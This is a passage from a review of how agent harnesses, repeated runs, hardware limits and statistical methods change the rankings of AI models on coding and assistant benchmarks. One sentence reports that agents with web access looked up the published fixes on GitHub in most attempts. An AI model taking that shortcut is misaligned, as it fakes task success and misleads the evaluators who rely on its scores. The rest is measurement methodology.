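To get a model's harness variance, one takes its average score, squares each harness's distance from that average, and averages the squares. GLM's average is 58.17, so its harness variance is

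$$\frac{(52.5-58.17)^2+(56.5-58.17)^2+(65.5-58.17)^2}{3} \approx 29.6$$

The same calculation down a column gives the model variance in one harness. The average harness variance is 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average model variance of 2.37.

The experiment also produced rank reversals. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine chances for two models to switch order.

| Lead, in points | Minimal | Improved | Full | Reversals |
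|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over GLM-5.1 | +2.5 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 over Kimi K2.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +5.0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 over Kimi K2.6 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 | 2 |

GPT leads GLM in the minimal and improved harnesses but not in the full one, so their order changes in two of the three comparisons between harnesses. The other two pairs of models also reverse twice each, for a total of six reversals in nine comparisons.

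This design allows at most six reversals. Each of the three pairs of models either keeps the same order under all three harnesses or has a different order under one of them, which counts as two reversals. If each harness ranked the models at random, the average would be 4.5 reversals, and all six would appear 47% of the time. The result would be about the same if the models were equally good and the harness had no effect on their order.

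Three of the six reversals depend on two half-point leads, each of which amounts to one task in one of the two runs. In the first run, both leads were ties, and only three reversals remain. The two runs never differ by more than a point in any cell, so chance variation between runs seems small. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show how much the scores would vary with other tasks. If two models get different results on 15 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.9 points, and no gap in the experiment exceeds 5.

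Another weakness of the 7.8 ratio is that it depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models with nearly identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which keeps the model variance low. They also made one harness deliberately minimal, which raises the harness variance. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls to about 4.5 (using sample variances, because there are then only two harnesses). Adding a hypothetical fourth model that scored 20 points below the average in every harness would reduce the ratio to about 0.2.

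Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They limit the thesis to models of comparable ability and do not claim that 7.8 is universal. They also acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "comparable" and that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to choose the models. Without a definition, the thesis is hard to refute, because any large difference between models could be dismissed by saying that the models were not comparable. A fair test would need a way to judge comparability before the experiment.

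The ratio can also be high when rankings are stable. Of the 18.48 in harness variance, about 16.7 comes from changes shared by all three models, whose average score rises from 53.2 to 58.0 to 63.2 across the harnesses. The other 1.8 or so is model-harness interaction, the part that can reorder models. This is three times the variance between the models' overall averages (0.6), but both are small enough that the choice of tasks could account for them.

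The better-supported finding is that the choice of harness affected product performance more than the choice of model. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised each model's score by between 8.5 and 13 points, while changing models within a harness raised it by at most 5. In the logs, models using the minimal harness often found a plausible repair and then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught more of these mistakes before the model submitted its work, which may explain the higher scores. A company choosing among these three models would have gained more from improving its harness than from picking the best model. The runs cost about $216 in total, so many evaluators could afford a small experiment like this.

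Zhang and colleagues also cite published scores, which are less convincing. They report that adding the search tool WarpGrep to the harness put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. But by their own figures the tool adds 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, so it could reverse a lead of only about 0.1 points, unless only one of the two models had it.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

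Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested whether the harness matters less as models improve, which would make the problem shrink with time. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace registered the predictions and analysis in advance, then ran five models in three harnesses on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

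The first harness, ReAct, is the standard loop in which a model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model plays three roles: a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then executes it from a fresh prompt. The table shows accuracy on Level 2.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
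|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% (69.8%) | 82.4% (65.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% (62.0%) | 71.0% (59.7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% (42.6%) | 24.5% (22.5%) |

A technical fault ended 314 Claude runs early, all in the two planning harnesses. The main Claude figures exclude those runs, and the figures in brackets count them as wrong. Opus gains 28 points from a change of harness if the failed runs are excluded and 14 if they are counted as wrong. Counting them as wrong lowers the planning harnesses' scores for a fault they didn't cause, but excluding them could inflate those scores if harder questions were more likely to trigger the fault.

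If failed runs are excluded, each of the three strongest models leads in one harness: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in the second and Gemini in the third. If failed runs are counted as wrong, GPT-5.5 leads in the first two and Gemini in the third. Most of these leads are small compared with their uncertainty. The clearest difference is in ReAct, where Opus trails GPT-5.5 by 21 points. In the planning harnesses, Opus is close to GPT-5.5 or ahead of it if failed runs are excluded.

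Starace predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst harness. On Level 1, leaving out the failed runs, the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depends on the harness the most. Starace offers two explanations but cannot decide between them. A poor harness may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or strong models may score so high on the easy questions that the harness can't make much difference.

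However, the harnesses did not have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the two planning harnesses had web search and an editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, and that only a comparison between the two planning harnesses avoids this problem. Between those two, the Level 2 gap is 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which is the order Starace predicted. The prediction may therefore have appeared to fail within the Claude family because of the tools. Gemini fits the prediction less well, since it is a strong model but its gap is 11 points.

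The clean comparison is also good evidence that the effect of the harness depends on the model. When the model has to write the whole plan first, Haiku scores 26 points lower and Gemini scores 11 points higher. Chance would not readily explain either difference, and both remain when the failed runs count as wrong. Gemini is far ahead in either harness, so the order of the two models doesn't change.

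Starace also planned to run the models with reasoning switched on, but left it off to control costs. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve agents' results in 21 of 36 comparisons. But a harness that makes a model plan before it acts might help most when the model cannot reason at length by itself, so the gaps between harnesses could be different under normal settings.

### Rankings in larger comparisons

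More recent studies use newer models and harnesses that people use in practice. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. TUA-Bench has 120 general tasks in a command-line environment, and ALE-CLI has 99 professional tasks. The team also used 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which is harder. The table shows Claude Opus 5's lead, in points, over GPT-6 Astra.

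| Harness | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +4.2 | −0.7 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | −1.0 | −5.4 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | −5.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| PI | −7.2 | −8.2 | −30.2 |

On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solves 36 tasks and GPT solves 31 in the OpenHands harness, but in PI, Claude solves 19 and GPT solves 38. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. If the scores are independent, Claude's lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error, GPT's lead in PI is about 3.6, and the 38-percentage-point change in the gap between them is about 3.1. The harness therefore fairly clearly affects the comparison, but it is less clear that Claude is ahead in OpenHands.

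On all three benchmarks, Claude does best relative to GPT in OpenHands and worst in PI, which would be unlikely to happen by chance across three separate sets of tasks. Claude leads in OpenHands on two of the benchmarks, but GPT leads in every harness on the third, ALE-CLI.

The logs show how a harness can suit one model and not another. PI provides very little support and by default sets no time limit on commands. GPT usually sets its own limits, and it gets its best scores in PI on two of the benchmarks. Kimi K3 often sets no limit. In one task, Kimi had to move text in an image and started an image editor without telling it to close. In PI, the command never returned, and the run ended 40 minutes later without a result. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that the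 editor had already saved the picture, checked it and passed.

OpenHands has a different rule that hurts Kimi. It ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action. This happened 55 times, 48 of them because Kimi repeated an edit command with a required part missing. Kimi scored highest with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. The researchers assembled that harness from an existing framework and, on two of the benchmarks, added a reminder of the time remaining, so its advantage may not be entirely due to the framework.

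*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and programming tasks, with one run per combination. Tasks give partial credit, and scores are averages out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first in six harnesses and second in Nanobot, where GLM-5.3-Flash beats it by 0.7 points. Lower-ranked models have closer scores and change places more. Kimi K3, for example, is ninth in Claude Code and third in OpenCode, where it scores 9.5 points higher.

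Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for the researchers to run themselves, had the largest change in score, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. In the runs the researchers inspected, Qwen repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files with shell commands. Qwen's low score is therefore more informative than o3's zero on software repair. It underestimates what Qwen can do in a suitable harness, but it also shows that Qwen adapts poorly to an unfamiliar one, which would matter to anyone who has to use Goose.

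Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models helps on new tasks. They chose the best harness for each model using part of the benchmark, then compared these choices with a single harness for all the models on the remaining tasks. The matched harnesses raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score by no more than 0.14. Some of the apparent differences in how well harnesses fit models may be due to the particular tasks tested, although the collapses have visible causes.

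Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four general-purpose harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks and also found that the best harness varies with the model and the task. They separately measured how often a run ended normally with output that could be graded, whether or not it was correct. The most reliable harness for a model by this measure was not always the one in which the model scored highest. Without this measure, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from wrong solutions or from runs that broke down. OpenCode was the best harness overall in this study and had the highest average score in *Harness-Bench*, so a general claim about harnesses may sometimes be more reliable than one about closely matched models.

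### Models in their makers' harnesses

Companies defend using their own harnesses by arguing that they train their models to work in them. If this training were always an advantage, a model's score in its maker's harness would reasonably measure the model at its best. Li and colleagues' results make it possible to check this for three companies. The table compares each model's score in its maker's harness with its best score in any other harness.

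| Model and its maker's harness | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | +3.5 | +1.1 | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | −2.7 | −2.2 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | −10.7 | −10.3 | +1.6 |

Only Claude Code comes first more than once, and Codex never comes first. Comparing one harness with the best of several others is a demanding test, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Claude Code beats the average of the other harnesses by 5 to 8 points on every benchmark. Codex is slightly below average on the first benchmark and slightly above it on the other two. DeepSeek's harness is well below average for its own model on two benchmarks, and it comes first on Terminal-Bench 4 by only one task, with the model solving just six of 63.

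*Harness-Bench* found a similar result for Codex. On the 274 general tasks, Codex is not the best harness for any of the three GPT-5.6 models, and it is second from last for two of them. It does better on the 26 tasks that involve images or other media, where it ranks first for two of the three models. The study included no Claude models, so it can't confirm Claude Code's advantage. *When Agents Fail* can't settle the question either, because it tested two models in their makers' own harnesses as fixed reference points and did not try them in other harnesses.

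A harness can also cost more without scoring higher, whether or not the model's maker built it. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% at $4.66 per task in PI and 52.4% at $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness. A model may not get its best score in its maker's harness, so a launch table that runs every model in its maker's harness may not show each competitor at its strongest.

### When the choice of model matters more

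Some contrary evidence comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Li and colleagues report that Huang and Sun's June 2026 analysis, *Does the harness matter?*, found a larger spread across models than across harnesses.

This is consistent with the thesis of Zhang and colleagues, which covers only models of similar ability. The spread in scores across models depends on how much the tested models differ, and they chose three that scored within a point of each other. Someone choosing among all available models needs results for a more varied group.

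*Harness-Bench* shows that how much the model matters relative to the harness depends on which models are compared. Among the eight models that the researchers used through commercial services, the variance between the models' average scores is 1.9 and the variance between the harnesses' averages is 1.7, so neither clearly matters more. Adding Gemma 4 31B, a smaller and weaker model, raises the model variance to about 12, roughly six times the harness variance, which rises only to about 1.9.

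The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Li and colleagues ran the same five models in the same four harnesses on every benchmark, so the rows below differ because of the tasks and how graders scored them.

| Benchmark | Range of the five models' averages | Range of the four harnesses' averages |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 7.1 points | 6.4 points |
| ALE-CLI | 8.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 47.2 points | 6.7 points |

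On the first two benchmarks, models and harnesses matter about equally. On Terminal-Bench 4, the models are so far apart that no harness could bring the weakest one near the top. Yet Claude and GPT also have their largest reversal on this benchmark. A harness can have a small effect on average scores while strongly affecting a particular pair of models, as OpenHands and PI do here. Comparing ranges or variances therefore can't show whether a given lead will hold in another harness, and someone has to run both models in more than one harness to find out.

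Even then, an unusual result may be due to luck. Both Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues counted one run for each combination of model, harness and task, and Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one for most of theirs. Part of what looks like a good or bad fit between a model and a harness may therefore disappear if the runs are repeated.

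## Repeated runs: how much of a lead is chance

A model that solves 62 of 100 tasks today may solve 59 tomorrow with the same harness, prompt and budget. Its score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

### The margin around a lead

Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks. The *standard error* of that score is the typical distance between it and the score the model would average over endless fresh draws of similar tasks. On a pass-or-fail test it depends only on the score $p$ and the number of tasks $n$:

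$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

The standard error of one model's score is about 2 points. If a second model has a similar score and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2.05^2 + 2.05^2}$, or 2.9 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or nearly 6 points, so two equally good models would differ by more than this in about one test out of 20.

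But scores on the same tasks are not independent, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models task by task. If $r$ is the correlation between their results, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, have no effect on the gap. Suppose the two models get different results on 100 of the 500 tasks (if their results were independent, they would differ on about 210). The standard error of the gap is then $\sqrt{100}/500$, or 2 points, and the margin of error narrows from nearly 6 points to about 4. This calculation needs no extra runs, but it does need published results for each task.

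The margin of error is wider when a test's questions are related. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a school mathematics test, are 250 problems translated into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this in real results, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Miller also gives an invented example of two models compared on three benchmarks. The first model leads by 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions. The second leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, and by 2.7 points on MGSM. Only the first model's lead is larger than its margin of error, but a reader who counted wins would choose the second model.

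Real leads at the top of a leaderboard are often smaller still. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified task by task. First and tenth place were 3.6 points apart, and no pair differed significantly. The test would usually have detected a difference of about 6.3 points.

### Running the same tasks again

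An agent's score also varies when the tasks stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, which describes how far a single run typically falls from the average, had a median of 1.5 points.

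Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the likeliest word every time, did not remove the variation. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that continued with "search" looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. This happens because the numerical calculations behind a model's output can vary slightly from run to run.

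To find how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the lead to be detected, $\Delta$. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, each model needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, a 5-point lead takes two runs per model, a 2-point lead takes nine and a 1-point lead takes 36.

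Nine runs can establish a 2-point lead on those 500 tasks, but they can't show that the model is 2 points better at software repair in general. In NIST's terms, reruns reduce the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, but not the part of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of tasks. The 2-point standard error for a score of 70% already covers both sources, so adding run-to-run variation would count it twice. If that model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across reruns, this variation accounts for about half of the variance. Even unlimited reruns would lower the standard error only from 2.05 to 1.4 points, and any further improvement would require more tasks.

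On simpler coding tests, reruns may help less. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers five runs of 99 coding problems. For the median model, about three quarters of the variation came from differences between problems that persisted across runs. Treating the 495 results as independent would make the error bars about half as wide as they should be for coding problems in general, and about twice as wide as they should be for those 99 problems. Even five runs were not enough to separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

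### Picking the best of several results

Developers can run a test five times and publish the highest score. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, calculated how much this raises the score on average when results follow a normal distribution. They studied repeated training of neural networks, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated tests. On average, the best of five results is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.539. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of five is on average about 1.7 points above the mean and the best of ten about 2.3.

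Suppose two models are equally good, and one developer publishes a single run while the other publishes the best of five. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the second developer's model comes out ahead five times out of six. Developers should therefore report the number of runs with the score. Bajgar and colleagues add that publishing the best result rewards whoever can afford the most runs.

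The same luck inflates the winning score when a company picks the best of several settings or private variants. Running the winner again, and publishing the new score whatever it is, removes the inflation that came from a lucky run. If the tasks also happened to suit that version, only testing it on new tasks will show this.

The top entry on a leaderboard is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so its score tends to be too high even when every developer submits one honest run. To estimate the size of this effect, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, found the leader on each sample and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, they estimated that the two leaders' score of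 79.2% was 0.9 points too high.

The method was checked by repeatedly splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, choosing a leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The leader's score was an average of 2.38 points lower on the second half, and the correction reduced that error to 0.73 points. The drop is larger here than on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A rise that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better, though it could still be real, since the old record was probably inflated too and part of the error cancels. Xu and colleagues considered only chance due to the tasks and did not rerun any models.

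### When the computer affects the score

Reruns on the same equipment can agree closely and still be misleading, because the scores of agents that write and run programs depend on the memory and processing power available. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only these resources. The strictest of six settings gave each task the recommended resources and stopped it as soon as it used more. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous setting, which had no limit.

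When the model had up to three times the recommended resources, its score changed by no more than chance could explain. The extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the model could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages, and its score rose by almost 4 points.

The resources available to models could also change their ranking. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory, so the limit affects which approach succeeds. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across several Claude models but varied in size. It did not rigorously test other companies' models.

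The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agentic coding tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched the set-up. A company could repeat its test ten times and report a narrow margin of error, but its lead could still come from more generous hardware.

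### Harness swaps compared with reruns

If ten identical runs can differ by six points, a six-point gap between two harnesses may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026) tested this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by comparing the differences between harnesses with the differences between reruns. They ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. They reran every model at least once, and reran five of them in all three harnesses.

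The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that annotators had rated hardest, and four also attempted a separate set of 447, of which 445 could be scored. Liu and Han counted how many tasks passed in one of two runs and failed in the other.

| What changed between the two runs | Median share of the 45 tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
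| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Switching harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same setup. The tasks that only one harness solved also varied between runs. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 tasks that only one of a pair of harnesses solved in each of the two runs. The same harness solved the task both times in five cases, and the other harness solved it the second time in seven, which is about the split expected by chance. Agents also edited much the same files after a switch of harness as after a rerun, but switching models led to different files more often.

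Equal medians do not rule out a small, steady advantage for one harness, because changes in both directions could hide it. Results on the larger task set limit how big that advantage could be. Comparing three pairs of harnesses on each of four models gives 12 differences in pass rate. For eight of them, the 90% confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Liu and Han first planned a limit of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the first runs on the larger set, so the count of eight deserves less weight than the intervals.

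The other four differences all involve OpenCode and the Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, so 34 of its attempts ended there, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation that the limit lowered OpenCode's score, but the increase could still be chance ($p = 0.076$).

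With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 14 points over two runs on the 45 hard tasks. On the larger set, the lead was under 2 points. An engineer would choose OpenCode after testing only DeepSeek on the hard tasks, but reject it after testing only Qwen3.8-27B.

The larger set also shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and by 3.4 in the second. The second lead was statistically significant on its own, but the combined lead of 1.8 points across both runs was not.

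Harnesses differed more clearly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, though Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the costs were within about 5% of one another.

The number of tasks limits the differences the study could detect. Two runs in different harnesses typically disagree on only about six of the 45 hard tasks, and all six would have to favour the same harness for the usual test to count the difference as significant. At that rate of disagreement, the largest possible difference is 13 points, and the test would miss it about half the time. With all 445 tasks, the test detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, so the study could easily have missed a real 2-point advantage for one harness with one model.

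### Which leads survive

Liu and Han set out to compare harnesses, but their results can also show whether the ranking of models changes. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks were solved in each run.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
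| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 19 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 11, 11 | 15, 13 |

In each harness, Claude Opus 5.5's worst run beats every other model's best run by at least 11 tasks, or 24 points. A lead this large is detectable on 45 tasks because it makes results differ on many more tasks than a change of harness does. In OpenCode, Opus failed seven tasks. Even if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved all seven, Opus would have won 18 of the 25 tasks on which they differed, a split that chance would produce about 4% of the time. On the larger set, Opus also leads by at least 9 points in every harness.

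DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview are much closer. HY4 leads by an average of 4.5 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek leads by 4.5 in OpenCode, and they tie in Claude Code. The lead reverses in both runs, so run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain it. Between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, the lead shifts by 9 tasks, or 20 points, which is about three standard errors if the two models' results are independent. But this shift is one of the largest among the table's 63 comparisons (21 pairs of models times three pairs of harnesses), so it probably overstates the effect. There are no HY4 results for the larger set, where DeepSeek's results hardly depended on the harness.

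A ranking can also be stable across reruns and still apply only to one kind of work. In three runs of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, HY4 came first each time, ahead of second-placed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 6.7, 3.5 and 8.1 points, while models with closer scores changed places. This is good evidence that HY4 does better on those tasks in that set-up, but Liu and Han's results show why the reruns don't establish that it is better at programming in general.

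On Liu and Han's larger set, the four models keep the same order in every harness, but the leads vary. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beats Qwen3.8-27B by about 5 points in Claude Code, 2 or 3 in mini-SWE-agent and more than 13 in OpenCode. A company that published only the OpenCode result would get the order right but greatly overstate the lead.

A large lead is therefore more likely to generalise, though not certain to, because chance or a change of harness would have to shift the scores further to reverse it. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' two harnesses, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4% over ten runs at their recommended temperatures. In the other, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. Chance cannot explain a 32-point lead over ten runs, but the lead almost disappeared in the second harness. More runs in the first harness would not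 have revealed this.

### Why other studies found larger harness effects

Liu and Han's results seem to conflict with the large gaps between harnesses in earlier experiments. Those experiments lacked reruns, and chance explains some of the gaps. If a score varies by 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks, it would vary by nearly 5 on 50 similar tasks, and two single runs could easily be 10 points apart. But a difference of that size is far too small to explain why o3 fell from 46% to zero, or why the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed by 38 points between two harnesses. Li and colleagues, who measured that change, did not fully match the models' settings, tools and budgets, which may have contributed to it.

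Some harnesses were not tested under equal conditions. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) shows how much the connection between a harness and a benchmark can affect the score. With a bare connection, GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness solved 19.3% of the tasks. It had to write its repair as a precisely formatted patch, and small errors in line numbers or spacing made many patches unusable. It solved 71.2% when it could edit the files directly and the test software produced the patch. An evaluator who compared the bare version with a well-connected rival would report a large harness effect that an adapter could remove.

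Liu and Han avoided one such problem by installing OpenCode's search program beforehand. OpenCode normally downloads the program when it first needs it, which fails without internet access. Without the program, OpenCode's solve rate on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 11 percentage points lower, although 45 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

Liu and Han also chose three mature products, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately made one harness minimal. Simplicity alone can't account for the contrast, because mini-SWE-agent is simple too and did about as well as the others on average. The step limit may matter more, because a harness that saves steps helps more when fewer steps are allowed. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps per task, compared with 50 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

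Finally, Liu and Han's agents worked offline. In earlier runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published repair on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Attempts that found it passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Blocking access removed this shortcut, but also any legitimate advantage from better web tools. In Starace's experiment, the harnesses had different web tools, which probably contributed to the gaps.

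The studies disagree mainly about how often a well-built harness suits one model much better than another. They disagree less about whether this can happen at all. Liu and Han also found such effects, in both directions, and they largely cancelled out in the averages. Running Zhang and colleagues' minimal and full harnesses alongside the three products, with reruns and with limits of both 50 and 300 steps, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the step limit.

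## Variance analysis of leaderboards: which ranking the data support

Testing many models with each of many harnesses, and repeating every run, is expensive, but leaderboards already contain thousands of results from different models, tasks and harnesses. Researchers can use these results to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and so how much of a ranking would carry over to other tasks or another harness. How much carries over depends heavily on whether the ranking is of models or of complete systems.

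### Signal and error

The method, *generalizability theory*, comes from psychological and educational testing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Suppose several examiners mark the essays of 30 students. The marks vary because some students write better, some examiners are stricter, and some examiners like a particular student's style. A strict examiner who takes five marks off every essay doesn't change the order of the students, but one who favours certain styles can.

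Here the students are the *object of measurement*, and the examiners are a *facet*, a condition that could reasonably have been different. On an agent leaderboard, the object might be the model, with tasks and harnesses as facets. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score from one set of conditions generalises to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The researcher therefore has to decide which conditions are acceptable before calculating anything. Harnesses will appear to matter more if the researcher accepts a deliberately minimal one than if they accept only mature products.

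Whether a model's fit with its harness counts as signal or error depends on the claim. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 did better in the SeeAct harness than in Browser-Use. For a company choosing a complete system, that advantage is signal because the company would be buying the model and harness together. A researcher ranking models would treat it as error, since it disappears in the other harness.

### The reliability of a model ranking

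Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent leaderboards. As before, reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects the differences one wants to measure. If every model attempts $n_i$ tasks in each of $n_a$ harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i n_a}}$$

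Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. $M$ stands for the model, $A$ for the harness (the "agent scaffold") and $I$ for the task (the "item").

| Term | Source of the variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2_M$ | Differences between models, averaged over all acceptable tasks and harnesses | Nothing, because this is the signal |
| $\sigma^2_{MA}/n_a$ | Model-harness interaction | More harnesses |
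| $\sigma^2_{IM}/n_i$ | Some models being better at particular tasks | More tasks |
| $\sigma^2_{IMA,e}/(n_i n_a)$ | Chance, and effects peculiar to one combination of model, task and harness | More tasks or more harnesses |

The formula has no term for a harness's average effect on scores, because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change the gaps between them. A set of tasks that is equally hard for every model doesn't change the gaps either. But the harness term can be left out only when all the models run in the same harnesses, and those in a launch table may not.

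As an example, take a model variance of 1, a model-harness variance of 0.8, a model-task variance of 1 and a residual of 3.29. The units are log-odds, which suit pass-or-fail tasks. A model one unit above average would pass about 73% of the time on a task that an average model passes half the time. The residual is $\pi^2/3$, a fixed value that comes with this kind of statistical model. With 50 tasks and one harness,

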